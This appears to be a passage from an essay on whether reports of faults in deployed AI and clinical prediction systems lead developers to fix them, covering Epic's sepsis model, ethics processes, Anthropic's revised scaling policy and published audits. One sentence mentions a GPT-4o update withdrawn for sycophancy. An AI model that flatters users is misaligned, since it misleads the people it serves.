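The public usually depends on developers to publish what they know. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers of general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they publish. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The use of models after release and the effects of that use were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

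The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the researchers changed the questions and added companies that had not taken part before. A company with a low score may still keep detailed records of harm and act on them every week, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't see those records, nor can a researcher who wants to know whether complaints lead to changes. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is partly a choice, although a company that sells mainly to other businesses may find it easier to be open than one with hundreds of millions of users.

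### Diagnosing the fault in Epic's model

Explaining why Epic's first model performed badly was harder than discovering that it did. The Michigan researchers pointed to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes that hospitals use inconsistently and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. In effect, the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

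Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Such differences can affect any feedback, because a hospital may report a fault and the company may honestly reply that its product meets the specification. The engineers of the alert tool could give that reply if they count only transfers to intensive care as deterioration.

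The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model's accuracy was 87% when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than guessing, when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered.

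The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Designers and operators each had an incomplete understanding of the model. Hospitals had the times of tests and treatments, and Epic knew how it had built the model. No single hospital could have diagnosed every problem, because only a comparison between hospitals could show which patients the model did worse on.

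### What Epic changed, and who uses it

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the billing-based definition with Sepsis-3, an international standard, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Some of them had also worked on the 2021 study. The hospitals used the new version for alerts and ran the old one silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients:

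| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest and highest of the four | 65% and 84% | 82% and 92% |
| Share of alerts that were correct, with the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better in all four health systems, but the comparison may have favoured it. The definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the prediction look correct, and only the new version was sending alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

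Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next twelve hours. The score threshold needed to find 60% of cases also varied across the four health systems, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

The model improved after outsiders criticised it, but the criticism may not have been the cause. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced the design or made the release more urgent. Hospitals could also have complained to Epic before that work began. Epic also said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The standard came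 out in 2016, two years before the model's release according to Wong and colleagues, so Epic could have reconsidered its definition of sepsis before hospitals began to rely on it.

After Epic released a better version, hospitals still had to install it. By Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations were using the old version in May 2025 and 78 the new one. In August 2025, four years after the study, the figures were more than 100 for the old version and 95 for the new one. The need for local training may explain some of the delay, because it is a lot of work for a hospital with two people in its IT department. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 visits.

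Other models may change even less. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles about 56 models that clinicians had begun to use. Developers had updated only seven of the models, or 13%, since their introduction. Four of the seven updates were recalibrations, which adjust how scores translate into probabilities but do not give the model new information. Recalibrating the alert tool would therefore not give it data on which patients had come back from dialysis.

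The 13% is probably too low, because researchers often publish an article soon after a model goes into use, which leaves out later updates. Also, a model that still works well doesn't need an update. But developers had tested only 27% of the models on data from elsewhere, so they often had little basis for knowing whether an update was needed.

### Whether ethics processes change decisions

A report can pass through every step and still not change the system because the company puts meeting its launch date first. Companies try to prevent this with codes of ethics, review boards and specialist staff, and a few researchers have studied whether these measures make a difference.

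The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics for people who work with computers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision at work. They asked some participants to consider the code when deciding and gave the others no such instruction. The two groups' decisions did not differ measurably.

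The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 84 people in each group and opinions evenly split, chance could shift the difference on one scenario by about 15 percentage points either way. It also tested only the weakest kind of ethics process, a document that people read once before answering questions about imaginary cases. Requiring a colleague to sign a form before an engineer can release a model might work much better, because it does not rely on persuasion. The result is good evidence that a well-written code is not enough.

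For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at companies. They found that company policies often had little connection with what teams did. The interviewees described three obstacles. Managers prioritised product launches, they rewarded measurable progress even though ethical improvement often can't be measured, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

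All three could stop a report about the alert tool. Suppose an ethics specialist at the company has persuaded an engineer to look into dialysis. The engineer postpones the work until after the spring release. In April he cannot show his manager any figure that it would improve, and in May a reorganisation moves him to another product. No one is then working on the report, even though no one rejected it.

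Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, and that the risk was greater for those from marginalised groups. Aviation rules protect people who report problems, but in these companies reporting could damage a person's career. Interviews cannot show how common this is, and frustrated staff may be more willing to talk than those whose objections succeeded quietly.

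The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in medicine in 2021. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 673 papers on hospital AI published up to the end of 2023 that mentioned at least one of these principles or an equivalent. On average, the papers discussed two principles in depth, both before and after the WHO published its guidance. Of the 44 papers that described developing a particular application, most discussed at least one principle in depth, but few put any into practice. None of these applications had reached routine use.

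The papers were least likely to discuss the principle that AI should be responsive and sustainable. Only 6% discussed it in depth, and none of the 44 did. This principle is the closest to the feedback gap, because the WHO uses "responsive" to mean that designers and users should keep examining whether a system works as expected where people use it. Published papers don't fully reflect practice, since a hospital can monitor a model carefully without publishing anything about it. The review's cut-off also leaves out nearly three years of recent work.

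### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can try to bind itself by announcing in advance how it will respond to a bad finding. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

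Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The argument has some force, because if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will build the most advanced models and the careful one will have less influence on laws and industry practice. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work, which give outsiders more to examine than a promise about a situation that had not yet arisen.

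But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The change also shows how little a voluntary promise binds the company that made it. Under the old policy, a finding that safeguards were inadequate led to a fixed response, but managers now weigh that finding against the position of competitors, at a time when stopping would be most expensive. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it. A hospital that relied on such a promise from a supplier would still be wise to put it in the contract.

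### Findings that did change systems

Feedback has sometimes led designers to change a system quickly. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints. Outside researchers have also gotten corrections from companies that had no obligation to them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. They examined the records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. In their 2019 paper, Obermeyer and colleagues report that they contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a version that predicted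 health as well as cost. This reduced the measured bias by 84%. It was an experiment, so it doesn't show how many hospitals later received a corrected product.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compared companies that an earlier audit had named with companies it had not. The earlier audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ because their software often got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in photographs. All three released new versions, and their error rates for these women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies might have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that naming them helped.

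In both cases, researchers could express the fault as one striking number and published it under their own names. A night nurse with a suspicion about dialysis has neither advantage. These successes are therefore good evidence that designers can correct a fault once it is public and measured, but weaker evidence that ordinary user reports reach them.

### Measures that would settle the question

Most of the disagreement is about facts that companies could easily record. The most useful fact would be the time from the first report of a fault to its correction, with a date for each of the five steps. If reports about the alert tool reached the company in two days but no engineer took them up for another eight months, the hospital would know that a better reporting form would not help.

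The company would have to count the reports it has not dealt with. Otherwise, it could lower its average correction time by ignoring difficult reports. Suppose it receives ten reports and corrects four of the faults, after 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, while the other six reports are still open after a year. The average for the corrected faults is 35 days, but the median time to correction for all ten is more than a year because over half are still open.

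A second measure should show whether the correction reaches the people it is meant to protect. For Epic's model, this would be the share of patients whose hospital used the new version one, two and three years after its release. A count of organisations is less informative, because an organisation may run one hospital or thirty.

A company could test whether ethics reviews change decisions by asking its product managers to write down their plans before each review and comparing those plans with what they do afterwards. If 48 of 50 plans were unchanged, the reviews might be a formality, or the managers might have learned to submit only acceptable plans. An outsider could tell which by checking some of the unchanged plans for serious faults.

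Experiments could test the reporting channel. A supplier with 40 hospitals could choose 20 at random and promise their nurses protection from blame and a reply from a named engineer within thirty days. The other 20 would keep the usual help desk. After a year, the supplier would compare how many distinct faults each group had reported, how many of those the supplier had corrected, and how many deteriorating patients the tool had missed in each group. A correction to shared software would reach all 40 hospitals, so the last comparison would work only for faults that the supplier can correct locally, such as a wrong threshold. An outside body should hold the results and publish them whatever they are, because the supplier has an interest in the outcome.
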